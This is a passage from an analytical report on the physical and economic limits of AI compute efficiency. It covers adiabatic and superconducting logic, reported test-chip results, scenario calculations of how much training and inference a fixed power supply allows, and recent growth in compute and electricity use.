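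AI arithmetic suits this approach fairly well. The main step in a matrix multiplication adds the product of a weight and an input to a running total. With whole numbers, subtracting the same product restores the old total, so the step is reversible as long as the weight and input are still available. Floating-point arithmetic, however, constantly rounds results, which loses information.

Reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits, matters in an adiabatic chip even when the chip uses far more energy than the Landauer bound. A circuit can recover the charge on a capacitor only through a connection that depends on whether the capacitor holds a 0 or a 1, so another signal must still carry that value. If no signal does, the circuit has to discharge the capacitor abruptly and lose the full switching energy. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, calculates that switching one 45-nanometre gate takes 720,000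 times the Landauer bound, so erasing a bit in an adiabatic chip dissipates hundreds of thousands of times that minimum.

### Charging slowly

An adiabatic circuit loses less than the usual ½CV² per charge, because its supply voltage rises gradually and the capacitor's voltage stays close behind. The loss follows from the current:

1. Delivering a charge of CV at a steady rate over a time t takes a current of I = CV/t.
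2. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R.
3. Over the time t, the heat is I²Rt = (RC/t) × CV².

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the circuit naturally takes to charge. If the supply voltage is lowered just as gradually, the charge returns to the supply with the same small loss.

Suppose a gate has a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a supply of 0.7 V. Its RC time constant is 10 picoseconds, and charging it abruptly loses 245 attojoules. Transistors also leak while the voltage ramps, at a rate assumed here to be 0.5 nanowatts.

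| Ramp time | Loss in the resistance | Leakage | Total | Saving compared with 245 aJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ns | 49 aJ | 0.05 aJ | 49 aJ | 5-fold |
| 1 ns | 4.9 aJ | 0.5 aJ | 5.4 aJ | 45-fold |
| 3.1 ns | 1.6 aJ | 1.6 aJ | 3.1 aJ | 78-fold |
| 10 ns | 0.5 aJ | 5 aJ | 5.5 aJ | 45-fold |
| 100 ns | 0.05 aJ | 50 aJ | 50 aJ | 5-fold |

The total is lowest when leakage and resistance waste equal amounts of energy. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) gives a general version of this minimum, which depends on the ratio between how long the circuit takes to respond and how long its state lasts without a supply. In the example, cutting leakage 100-fold would lower the minimum loss 10-fold, with a ramp that takes ten times as long.

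The table overstates the advantage of adiabatic logic in one respect. A conventional gate uses switching energy only when its output changes, but Thornton points out that an adiabatic circuit charges every node in every cycle. If a conventional circuit charges and discharges 10% of its capacitance per cycle, it loses an average of 49 aJ per gate. An adiabatic gate with 1 ns ramps loses 9.8 aJ in every cycle, so the saving is only fivefold, even before counting leakage. Multipliers that are always busy with varied data switch more often, and if 25% of the capacitance were charged and discharged per cycle, the saving would be about 12-fold.

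Some circuit designs also fail to recover all their charge, because a transistor stops conducting below its threshold voltage. In two of the eight designs Thornton compares, this wastes about a tenth of CV² in each cycle, no matter how slowly the voltage ramps. Designs that pair nMOS and pMOS transistors avoid this loss but need more transistors.

### The power clock

An adiabatic chip needs a power supply whose voltage rises and falls with the clock and that takes back the charge it has delivered. This supply, called a power clock, usually contains a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor (in its simplest form, a coil of wire) and the chip's own capacitance.

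The resonator has to handle roughly as much power as a conventional chip would consume, since the same charge still moves in and out of the logic. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) argues that inductors are the main reason none of the dozen or so research programmes that made adiabatic test chips has led to a commercial product. He modelled copper inductors built on top of a 100 W chip of one square centimetre, running at 1 GHz. Their quality factor, which measures how little energy an oscillation loses per cycle, was about 6 for one shape and 13 for another. In his model, the quality factor is also the largest factor by which energy use could fall, before counting any loss in the logic itself.

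His solution is to make the inductors from thin superconducting films, which store energy in the motion of electrons and have no resistance. In his simulation, the circuit recycled 29/30 of the energy from one cycle to the next. However, the films must be kept very cold, and he calculates that converting a chip like NVIDIA's B200 would take hundreds of layers. He expects the films to be used first in chips that control quantum computers, which already operate near 4 K and need only one or two layers.

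Michael Frank's group at Sandia National Laboratories designed a resonator that adds oscillations at several frequencies to produce a trapezoidal wave, with straight ramps and flat tops. Frank and Edwards report a quality factor of about 3,000 in simulation, over 200 times that of the better copper inductor. But the simulation used a simple stand-in for the chip, and the group had not yet built a prototype.

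### What test chips have achieved

Sandia's project also produced a logic family called S2LAL, which keeps every part of the circuit connected to a supply. In an earlier family, 2LAL, some parts temporarily disconnect, drift in voltage and lose energy when they reconnect. S2LAL avoids this loss, but according to Thornton it needs about twice as many transistors per stage and a clock with eight phases. In simulations of simple circuits, the energy lost fell to about 2 aJ per transistor, even though the transistors were old types running at 1.8 or 3.3 V. Sandia News reports that the simulated efficiency gains reached three orders of magnitude. The team also made a test chip with 180-nanometre transistors, but neither figure was measured on it.

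The best-known measurements come from Vaire Computing, a London company that Frank has since joined. Its Ice River chip is made with 22-nanometre transistors and has the resonator on the chip. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reports that simulations done before the chip arrived suggested it would recover 50% of its energy. BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip* (2025) adds that this figure covered only the resonator and left out other significant uses of energy.

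Tests in August 2025 gave a lower result. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises an EE Times report, gives recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at a data rate of 500 MHz. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor R as the energy the logic uses divided by the energy lost per cycle, so the recovered share is 1 − 1/R, or 44% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder. The adder's figure agrees with the 30% in Science News.

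The adder might save less energy against the best conventional design. Quantum Zeitgeist says the resonator was compared with a standard square-wave driver, so the comparison may not show how a well-optimised ordinary adder would perform. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, told Clarke that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would aim to be competitive in performance, power and area.

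A chip from the University of Edinburgh saved a larger share of its energy but ran much more slowly. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 16 artificial neurons that recognises which way an arrow points in an 8 × 8 image. A simulated conventional version used 2.1 to 6.8 times as much energy. The chip's power clock was on a separate circuit board. The energy measurement included the supply for the network's weights but not the ordinary supply for the comparators that produce each neuron's output.

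Energy recovery can also save power without reversible logic. *Resonant Energy Recycling SRAM Architecture* (2020) describes a memory chip with a small inductor for every 8 kilobytes. It used 20–30% less power than an otherwise similar memory and needed 2% more area.

| Test chip | Transistors | Speed | Energy saved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaire, capacitors | 22 nm | 500 MHz | 44% | The same load on a square-wave driver |
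| Vaire, adder | 22 nm | 500 MHz | 29% | The same load on a square-wave driver |
| Edinburgh neural network | 130 nm | 1 MHz | 52–85% | A simulated conventional design |
| Resonant SRAM | 28 nm | 200 MHz–1 GHz | 20–30% | A similar conventional memory |

The chips that ran at hundreds of megahertz saved less than half of their energy, a less than twofold gain in efficiency. AI chips have doubled in efficiency every two to three years, so a commercial reversible chip would need to save much more energy than these prototypes did to justify a new way of designing circuits.

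### Speed, area and cost

AI computations run in parallel, so an operator can use more adiabatic chips and run each one more slowly. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports this as the usual reply to critics who object that the chips are slow. Leakage aside, halving a chip's speed halves the energy it loses per operation, so twice as many chips do the same work with half the power. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which shortens the wires between them.

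The reply is physically sound, but the approach is expensive, as it is for ordinary chips that run slowly at low voltage. At the 2023 prices that Ho and colleagues reported, buying a second H100 to halve the energy per operation would have cost 20 times as much as the electricity it saved over five years.

Tight limits on power density can also favour adiabatic chips. Power grows in proportion to clock frequency in a conventional chip, but with the square of the frequency in an adiabatic one, because faster voltage ramps also lose more energy per operation. Cutting the power 100-fold therefore slows a conventional chip 100-fold but an adiabatic one only 10-fold. In a model based on industry roadmap data, Frank and Edwards found that adiabatic logic at standard voltages had up to a 21-fold advantage in throughput, at 0.18 W per square centimetre. With optimised voltages, they estimated an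 advantage of about 400-fold for chips limited to 0.01 W each.

An H100 dissipates about 86 W per square centimetre, nearly 500 times the power density at which the model gave a 21-fold advantage. If the square-root rule still holds at that density, almost no advantage remains. The large gains therefore apply to cool, slow chips, perhaps in tall stacks, and not to a GPU redesigned to run at its present speed and power.

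The extra chip area adds to the cost. Vaire expects to need slightly more silicon, but Thornton says most designs carry each signal on two complementary wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors.

Design software is another obstacle, since engineers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton's open-source tool converts ordinary circuit descriptions into adiabatic ones and chooses among designs by their energy use. On 19 circuits not used to develop the tool, its optional improvements lowered the energy use of 15, but typically by only about 9%. Thornton expects adiabatic logic to handle repetitive arithmetic in accelerators while conventional logic handles control. Vaire plans to hide the reversible parts behind a conventional interface so that existing software can still run.

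### Computing inside the memory

Compute-in-memory designs do the arithmetic where the weights are stored, which avoids fetching them from memory. This reduces the energy used to move data along wires. Analogue versions also replace thousands of transistor switching events with a single physical process.

In the Edinburgh chip, for example, each weight is a capacitor whose size represents its value. Input bits control which capacitors connect to the power clock, and the charge spreads over a shared wire until the wire's voltage reflects the weighted sum. A comparator then turns the result into a 0 or a 1. All 64 inputs of a first-layer neuron contribute at once, without moving any weights.

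Precision is the main difficulty. Random thermal motion disturbs the voltage on a capacitor by about √(kT/C), which is 1.4 mV for the chip's 2-femtofarad units. Each additional bit of precision requires halving the noise, which takes four times the capacitance and energy. Differences between manufactured parts can matter even more than thermal noise. Voltages inside the Edinburgh chip differed from their predicted values by about 18 mV on average, and most errors occurred when the two voltages being compared were less than 30 mV apart. The five chips tested were 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the software version, which scored 98.65%.

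Size is also a problem. The Edinburgh chip's unit capacitor is 2.7 micrometres wide, so a model with a trillion weights, at one capacitor each, would need about 7 square metres of silicon, the area of 9,000 H100s. Newer processes would shrink this area. The chip's weights are also permanent, so a new model would require a new chip. Digital compute-in-memory avoids the analogue errors and can change its weights, but it still needs room for all of them.

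### Stacked memory and optical links

Placing memory directly on top of logic shortens the wires between them. Dense stacking is central to Chen and colleagues' plan for a 1,000-fold gain in AI efficiency. AMD has sold processors with SRAM stacked on logic since 2022, but SRAM is too bulky to hold a large model, so stacking DRAM would bring a larger benefit.

The benefit depends heavily on the workload. Wittig estimates that moving data takes up to 90% of HBM's power, which suggests that stacking could cut the energy of a memory read by at most about tenfold. When a chip generates text for one user, nearly all the energy goes into reading weights, so a tenfold cut would make generation about 9.5 times as efficient. In the large matrix multiplications that Liu and colleagues measured, HBM reads used only 3.8% of the energy, so the same cut would save about 3% of the total energy. Heat is the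 main barrier. Memory above a 1,000 W processor would sit in the path of its cooling, and DRAM loses its stored charge faster when it is hot.

Optical links save energy over longer distances because light travels many metres with little loss, but converting the signal at both ends takes energy. Dally's figure for on-chip wires is 0.1 pJ per bit per millimetre, so if the two conversions together took 1 pJ per bit, an optical link would use less energy than a wire only beyond 10 millimetres. That makes optics useful between chips and between racks, but not inside an arithmetic unit.

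Optical links are closer to the market than the other technologies in this section. In 2025 NVIDIA announced network switches with optical converters in the same package as the chip and claimed 3.5 times the power efficiency of earlier optical networking. The claimed gain applies only to the network, which accounts for a small share of a data centre's power. Lasers also draw power when no data is flowing, so a lightly used link saves less.

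### Steeper transistors

Transistors that turn off more sharply than 60 mV per decade would allow a lower supply voltage, which would reduce the energy used by both transistors and wires. A tunnelling transistor that worked at 0.3 V would use 5.4 times less switching energy than one at 0.7 V with the same capacitance.

A steep slope alone saves a limited amount of energy because it reduces only the 0.2 V allowed for leakage in Datta's half-volt minimum. Halving the subthreshold swing to 30 mV per decade would lower the total to 0.4 V, saving only 36% of the switching energy. Larger savings require more current at low voltage, which has been difficult to achieve in tunnelling transistors because few electrons pass through the barrier. No large commercial processor uses these transistors.

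### Cold and superconducting chips

Cooling an ordinary CMOS chip also makes its transistors turn off more sharply. DeBenedictis reports that a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, aims to improve performance per watt 25-fold at 77 K. If that target excludes the refrigerator's power use, even an ideal refrigerator would reduce the gain to about 6-fold.

Superconducting logic replaces transistors with Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors. These junctions can switch with far less energy than transistors, and the wires between them have no resistance. Some versions are adiabatic too. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which an 8-bit adder lost 24 kT per junction. At 4 K this is 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ J, less than half the Landauer bound at room temperature.

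Refrigeration cancels much of the advantage. An ideal refrigerator would raise the total to 0.1 aJ per junction. Large real refrigerators use several hundred joules to remove each joule at 4 K, and at 500 joules the total is about 0.7 aJ. A modern transistor uses 31 aJ per cycle, so the junction would still be more than 40 times as efficient. But this compares only single devices, and a superconducting circuit may need a different number of devices for the same task.

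A newer device, a memory bit that stores data in a single whirlpool of superconducting current, comes even closer to the thermodynamic minimum. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports that it uses an estimated five times that minimum. Its claimed energy advantage over present chips is a million-fold before cooling, but would fall to about 2,000-fold with a refrigerator that uses 500 joules per joule of heat removed. The comparison covers one memory bit without the circuits needed to address it.

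Whole superconducting accelerators keep much less of the energy advantage that their devices have. MIT's *Zeptojoule Computing* models AI accelerators built from superconducting devices with a 100-fold energy advantage. One array of multipliers used only 5 times less energy than its conventional counterpart, and how engineers assigned work to an accelerator could change its efficiency nearly 20-fold. If the 5-fold figure leaves out refrigeration, the array would use more energy than the conventional one once cooling is included. Superconducting circuits are also much larger than transistors and lack a dense memory of their own, so a large model's weights would probably have to stay in warmer memory. Every wire from there to the cold chip would carry heat into it.

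## Scenario calculations: how much AI training and inference a fixed power supply allows

Multiplying a limit in FLOP/J by a chosen power supply, period and utilisation gives an amount of AI work. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions about the limit, memory, cooling and the price of chips.

### One training run

Suppose a site receives 1 GW and trains a single model for 100 days.

1. 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so the site uses 8.6 × 10¹⁵ J.
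2. A site full of Rubin GPUs performs about 1.4 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule at peak speed.
3. At 40% utilisation, the run performs 8.6 × 10¹⁵ × 1.4 × 10¹³ × 0.4, or about 4.8 × 10²⁸ FP4 operations.

At the central estimate of the CMOS limit, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4/J, the same electricity would support about 1.6 × 10³¹ operations. The table also includes other precisions, the lower limit that Frank and Edwards derived for practical circuits, and values one standard deviation above and below Ho and colleagues' estimate. The conversions between precisions assume that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits.

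| Efficiency | FP16 operations | FP8 operations | FP4 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin site | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Frank and Edwards's practical limit | 3 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Ho and colleagues, low | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10³¹ |
| Ho and colleagues, high | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10³¹ |

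The Rubin row includes the power of a whole site, while the limit rows cover only the chips. If 58% of the power reached the accelerators, as in Google's measurements, the limit rows would fall by 42%. If utilisation were 20%, as in many large runs, every row would halve. These corrections are small compared with the disagreement over the limit itself, where estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

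A real training run gives a rough check on the Rubin row. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate that this run consumed 0.31 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ J. That is 4.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The figure for the Rubin example is 6.4 × 10¹¹ for FP16, which is plausible for newer chips.

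Near the efficiency limit, supplying energy might be easier than manufacturing and paying for enough chips. A 1 GW site at the central estimate would have a peak speed of 4.7 × 10²⁴ FP4 operations per second, as much as 134 million Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA's design would put about 400,000 of those GPUs in a site of that size. Reaching 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations per second with circuits like those of Dally's test chip at 0.46 V would take about 2.3 square kilometres of silicon. Smaller transistors would reduce that area, but the site would still need an enormous number of chips.

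### Inference in tokens per joule

A language model performs about two operations per weight used for each token it generates, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 40% utilisation and FP4, a Rubin site could do the arithmetic for 28 tokens per joule, and chips at the central limit could do it for 9,400.

Memory traffic makes the second figure unrealistic. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 4 × 10¹¹ bits. Reading a bit from DRAM takes about 5 pJ, according to Ho and colleagues, so reading the weights takes 2 J per pass through the model. Users served together share this energy. The table adds the memory energy to the energy for arithmetic, which slightly overstates Rubin's energy use because the chip's power rating already includes its memory.

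| Users served together | Tokens per joule, Rubin | Tokens per joule, arithmetic at the CMOS limit | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.02-fold |
| 100 | 18 | 50 | 2.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 27 | 470 | 18-fold |
| 10,000 | 28 | 3,300 | 117-fold |

Even 10,000 users would not be enough in practice, because the chip must still read each conversation's own record. If that record is 1 gigabyte, reading it for every token uses 0.04 J, which limits output to 25 tokens per joule however efficient the arithmetic becomes. A large gain in inference therefore requires lower-energy memory access, shorter records, or models that read less of the record for each token.

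Real services fall far below the table's figures. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours (Wh) to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The answer takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule, roughly a hundredth of what the Rubin example assumes. The share for development explains part of the difference, and older chips, higher precision, idle machines and serving few users at a time could also contribute.

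A 1 GW site could answer 40 billion messages a day at 0.6 Wh per message, or about five for every person on Earth. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more energy. Our World in Data reports an estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that an agent request involving reasoning takes around 50 Wh in the GPUs alone. The same site could handle at most 480 million such requests a day. If every part of the system became 200 times as efficient, such a request would take 0.25 Wh, about as much as Google's median text prompt in 2025.

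### All the world's energy

To estimate the largest possible training run on CMOS chips, Ho and colleagues considered one that lasts a year and uses as much energy as the whole world did in 2021, about 5 × 10²⁰ J. At their limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, this run could perform about 10³⁵ operations, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. They suggest that a larger run would probably need a radical change, such as adiabatic computing.

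World primary energy includes the fuel used by power stations, not just the electricity they produce, as well as energy for transport, heating and industry. The next table uses more recent figures from Our World in Data and smaller energy budgets. Like the original calculation, it assumes 100% utilisation.

| Energy used in a year | Joules | FP16 operations, Rubin site | FP16 operations, CMOS limit |
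|---|---|---|---|
| World primary energy, 2024 | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10³³ | 1.9 × 10³⁵ |
| World electricity, 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³² |

At 40% utilisation, all the world's electricity would support 1.3 × 10³⁴ operations at the efficiency limit, about a tenth of the headline figure. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out the cost of such a run and the difficulty of linking so many chips. Their limit is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

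By this calculation, energy limits allow much larger training runs but not a long continuation of past growth. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4 in 2025, a single training run would reach 10³⁵ operations in about 2037. Even with chips at their estimated efficiency limit, that run would need all the world's energy.

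### The Forethought estimate

In a rough 2025 note from Forethought, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill consider the broader question of how far AI could progress if physics were the only constraint. They measure progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better software.

By one estimate, better CMOS chips could provide about 2 orders of magnitude of growth, or 6 in total if chips approach the Landauer bound. A larger energy supply could add about 5 more on Earth, plus another 9 if solar panels in space captured all the Sun's output. Software could add about 13. With chips near the Landauer bound, the total is about 24 orders of magnitude using energy from Earth and 33 using all the Sun's energy.

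**Chips.** The two chip estimates use different baselines. The estimate of 2 orders of magnitude comes from comparing the CMOS limit with the H100 at FP16, whereas the estimate of 6 comes from dividing 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J by a present value of 10¹³ FLOP/J at 8 bits. This difference matters little, because the CMOS limit at 8 bits is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, which is 117 times the present value, or still about 2 orders of magnitude.

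The upper figure is much less certain because it assumes only 10 erasures per operation. Counting one erasure for every gate in an ordinary multiplier reduces the possible efficiency gain from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 5, and allowing for reliable switching reduces it to about 3. Most of the range between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude therefore depends on machines that nobody knows how to build.

**AI's share of electricity.** The note estimated that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and supposed that this share could grow 100-fold, to 10–30%. Our World in Data puts the share of AI-focused data centres at 0.49% in 2025. Growth from there to 10–30% would be 20- to 61-fold, or 1.3 to 1.8 orders of magnitude instead of the note's 2.

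**Solar power on Earth.** Another factor of 3,000 comes from capturing more energy with solar panels. The world's primary energy use averages about 20 terawatts (TW), and 3,000 times that is 60,000 TW, a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Panels that convert a quarter of the light into electricity could not supply that much even if they covered the whole Earth. The factor of 3,000 is more defensible if it refers to electricity, which averages 3.6 TW. Panels would then have to cover at least a quarter of the Earth's surface, nearly as much as all its land.

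The software estimate starts from a guess that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times (5 orders of magnitude) what a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. The note adds 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, and the midpoint of 8 brings the total to 13. If a model of similar ability needs only 10²⁶ operations, the total falls to 10. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) keeps the hardware figures but lowers the software estimate to about 12 orders of magnitude in its detailed discussion.

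The nearer limits are more useful for planning. With CMOS chips and no growth in the world's electricity supply, the revised figures allow 117 times as much computation per joule and 20 to 61 times as much electricity for AI. Physical AI compute could then grow roughly 2,000- to 7,000-fold, which would take six to eight years at the recent rate of 3.3-fold growth per year.

### Where recent growth came from

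Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the efficiency of leading chips has improved about 1.4-fold a year. Because growth factors multiply, efficiency's share of the growth is ln 1.4 / ln 3.3, or 28%. The rest comes from a 2.4-fold yearly increase in the chips' combined electrical power.

Other records give similar shares:

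| Record | Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Efficiency's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips, at the 40% trend | 3.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 28% |
| All AI chips, at NVIDIA's FP8 rate | 3.3-fold | 1.28-fold | 21% |
| Largest single site, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 30% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.34-fold | 32% |

The single-site figures come from two Epoch AI series, in which record computing capacity doubles every seven months and record power every ten. The difference implies an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, close to the trend for chips.

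Efficiency improves unevenly, which annual averages don't show. Epoch AI's chip sales data list each model's rated power and its speed in H100-equivalents. Among chips sold by NVIDIA and Google, the power per H100-equivalent fell from about 1,200 W in the last quarter of 2022 to 800 W in the third quarter of 2023, as the H100 replaced the older A100. A year later it was about 830 W. The computing capacity sold per quarter grew 2.6-fold over that year, and all of this growth came from selling more chips and using more power. Efficiency didn't improve that year partly because of the H20, which has a higher power rating for its speed, and partly because the industry was between chip generations.

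That year is a small example of growth without better efficiency. Buyers kept expanding because chips and power were available. But in a permanent stall, no new generation of chips would arrive to relieve the pressure on power supplies.

### Growth when efficiency stalls

The effect of a stall in efficiency depends on how fast power can grow. The table multiplies four rates of power growth by three rates of efficiency growth. The middle efficiency rate, 5% a year, is close to what industry roadmaps project from better devices alone.

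| Power supply | Compute growth at 40% a year | At 5% a year | With no efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 months, like the largest sites | 3.2-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Doubles every year, like the power for frontier training | 2.8-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Triples in five years, like the IEA's base case | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Stays fixed | 1.4-fold | 1.05-fold | None |

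If power doubles every year, a 100-fold increase in compute takes 4.5 years with the 40% annual efficiency gain and 6.6 years without it. If power follows the IEA's path, it takes 8 years with the gain and 21 without. Efficiency has supplied less than a third of recent compute growth, but its share would rise if power became scarce.

Power has not yet become that scarce. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. According to IEA figures reported by Our World in Data, AI-focused centres used 155 TWh over the year, an average of 18 GW. This average is below the year-end capacity because capacity grew throughout the year and sites seldom draw all the power they could.

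Forecasts of AI power demand differ widely. In its base case, the IEA expects AI-focused data centres worldwide to use 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW. Ostrovsky calculates that if the present trend continued, AI data centres in the United States alone would reach 100 GW by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 GW for all American industry in 2025. Our World in Data notes that some analysts consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand.

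Neither forecast includes enough power to sustain the recent growth in compute for long. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, it would be 98 times as large after five years. With efficiency improving 40% a year, this would require about 550 GW, or 15% of the electricity the world generated in 2025. Without improvement, it would require 2,900 GW, or 80% of that generation. The IEA's base case would support only a 16-fold increase, even with the efficiency gains.

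The power available at a single site also limits training. Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, while training a frontier model could require 10 GW by 2030. Developers could link several sites with optical fibre, but total supply would still limit them. Data centres could also free up 76 GW of existing capacity on the American grid if they could cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times, though Ostrovsky points out that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

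### What the electricity costs

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of power for an H100 cost about a tenth as much as the chip, at 2023 prices and $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The ratio is similar for a whole site. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a 1.1 GW site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. At the same electricity price, power for the site at full load would cost about $1 billion a year, and five years of it would cost 14% as much as the site itself.

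For the 100-day training run, the sums are:

1. 8.6 × 10¹⁵ J is 2.4 billion kWh, which costs $240 million.
2. A 1 GW site at New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt would cost about $32 billion. Spread evenly over five years, 100 days of its use costs $1.7 billion.
3. The total is about $2 billion, of which electricity makes up 12%.

Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of the run by only 12%. This is why operators have been willing to pay for expensive power, such as power from on-site gas turbines, when it lets them start sooner.

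The efficiency limit caps how much computation a dollar of electricity can power. One dollar buys 10 kWh, or 3.6 × 10⁷ J. At the limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16/J, that is enough for 1.0 × 10²² operations, compared with 5 × 10¹⁹ on an H100 at full speed. Ho and colleagues conclude that as long as energy prices stay flat, cheaper chips cannot push the cost of computing below this limit.

Hardware is still far too expensive for that limit to matter. An H100 running at full speed for five years performs about 5 × 10¹⁸ FP16 operations per dollar of its $30,000 price. Chips would have to become about 2,000 times cheaper per operation before their cost matched the cost of electricity at the limit. If efficiency stayed at the H100's level, only a tenfold fall in chip prices would be needed to make electricity half the total cost.

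For now, the cost of building sites limits growth more than the cost of electricity does. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and argues that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys about 31 GW of new sites, roughly equal to the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Doubling capacity again the following year would take about twice as much money, unless the cost per gigawatt fell.

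### Better algorithms as a substitute

One objection to all these calculations is that FLOP/J matters less than how well developers use each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and modelled capability as

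C = k log F + b

where F is the number of training operations, k measures how much capability grows with training compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms.

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the training recipe stayed the same, so differences in capability came mainly from the amount of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

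At that rate, three years of algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for training by as much as the 207-fold improvement that may remain in CMOS would reduce the energy per computation. But the rate is very uncertain. The estimate from Llama 2 is a factor of 4 a year, the estimate from Llama 3.1 is 20, and the full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 result differs so much, and they trust it less.

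Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training. A commenter notes that the largest models could still have used more. A 1 GW Rubin site could perform 10²⁶ FP8 operations in about ten hours at 40% utilisation, so energy can hardly limit a final training run of that size.

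However, Ostrovsky shows that the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes into experiments, including those that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this dependence with a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times as much labour with the same compute would then speed up progress 3.5-fold, while ten times as much of both would speed it up tenfold. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula reflects the fact that researchers without spare compute cannot test all their ideas. If AI systems supply the extra labour, running them also takes electricity.

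Many algorithmic improvements also work best in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might save only 10% of the work in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, some future techniques of this kind would bring little benefit. Davidson guesses that the effect on measured progress is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithms every few months at close to their current scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues left the effect out of their equation because they lacked the data to test it.

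Better algorithms can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for a fixed task, and over a few years they have probably contributed more than improvements in chip efficiency. They are a less reliable substitute for growth in compute, because finding them takes compute and some of them help only at large scale.

### Demand for cheaper AI

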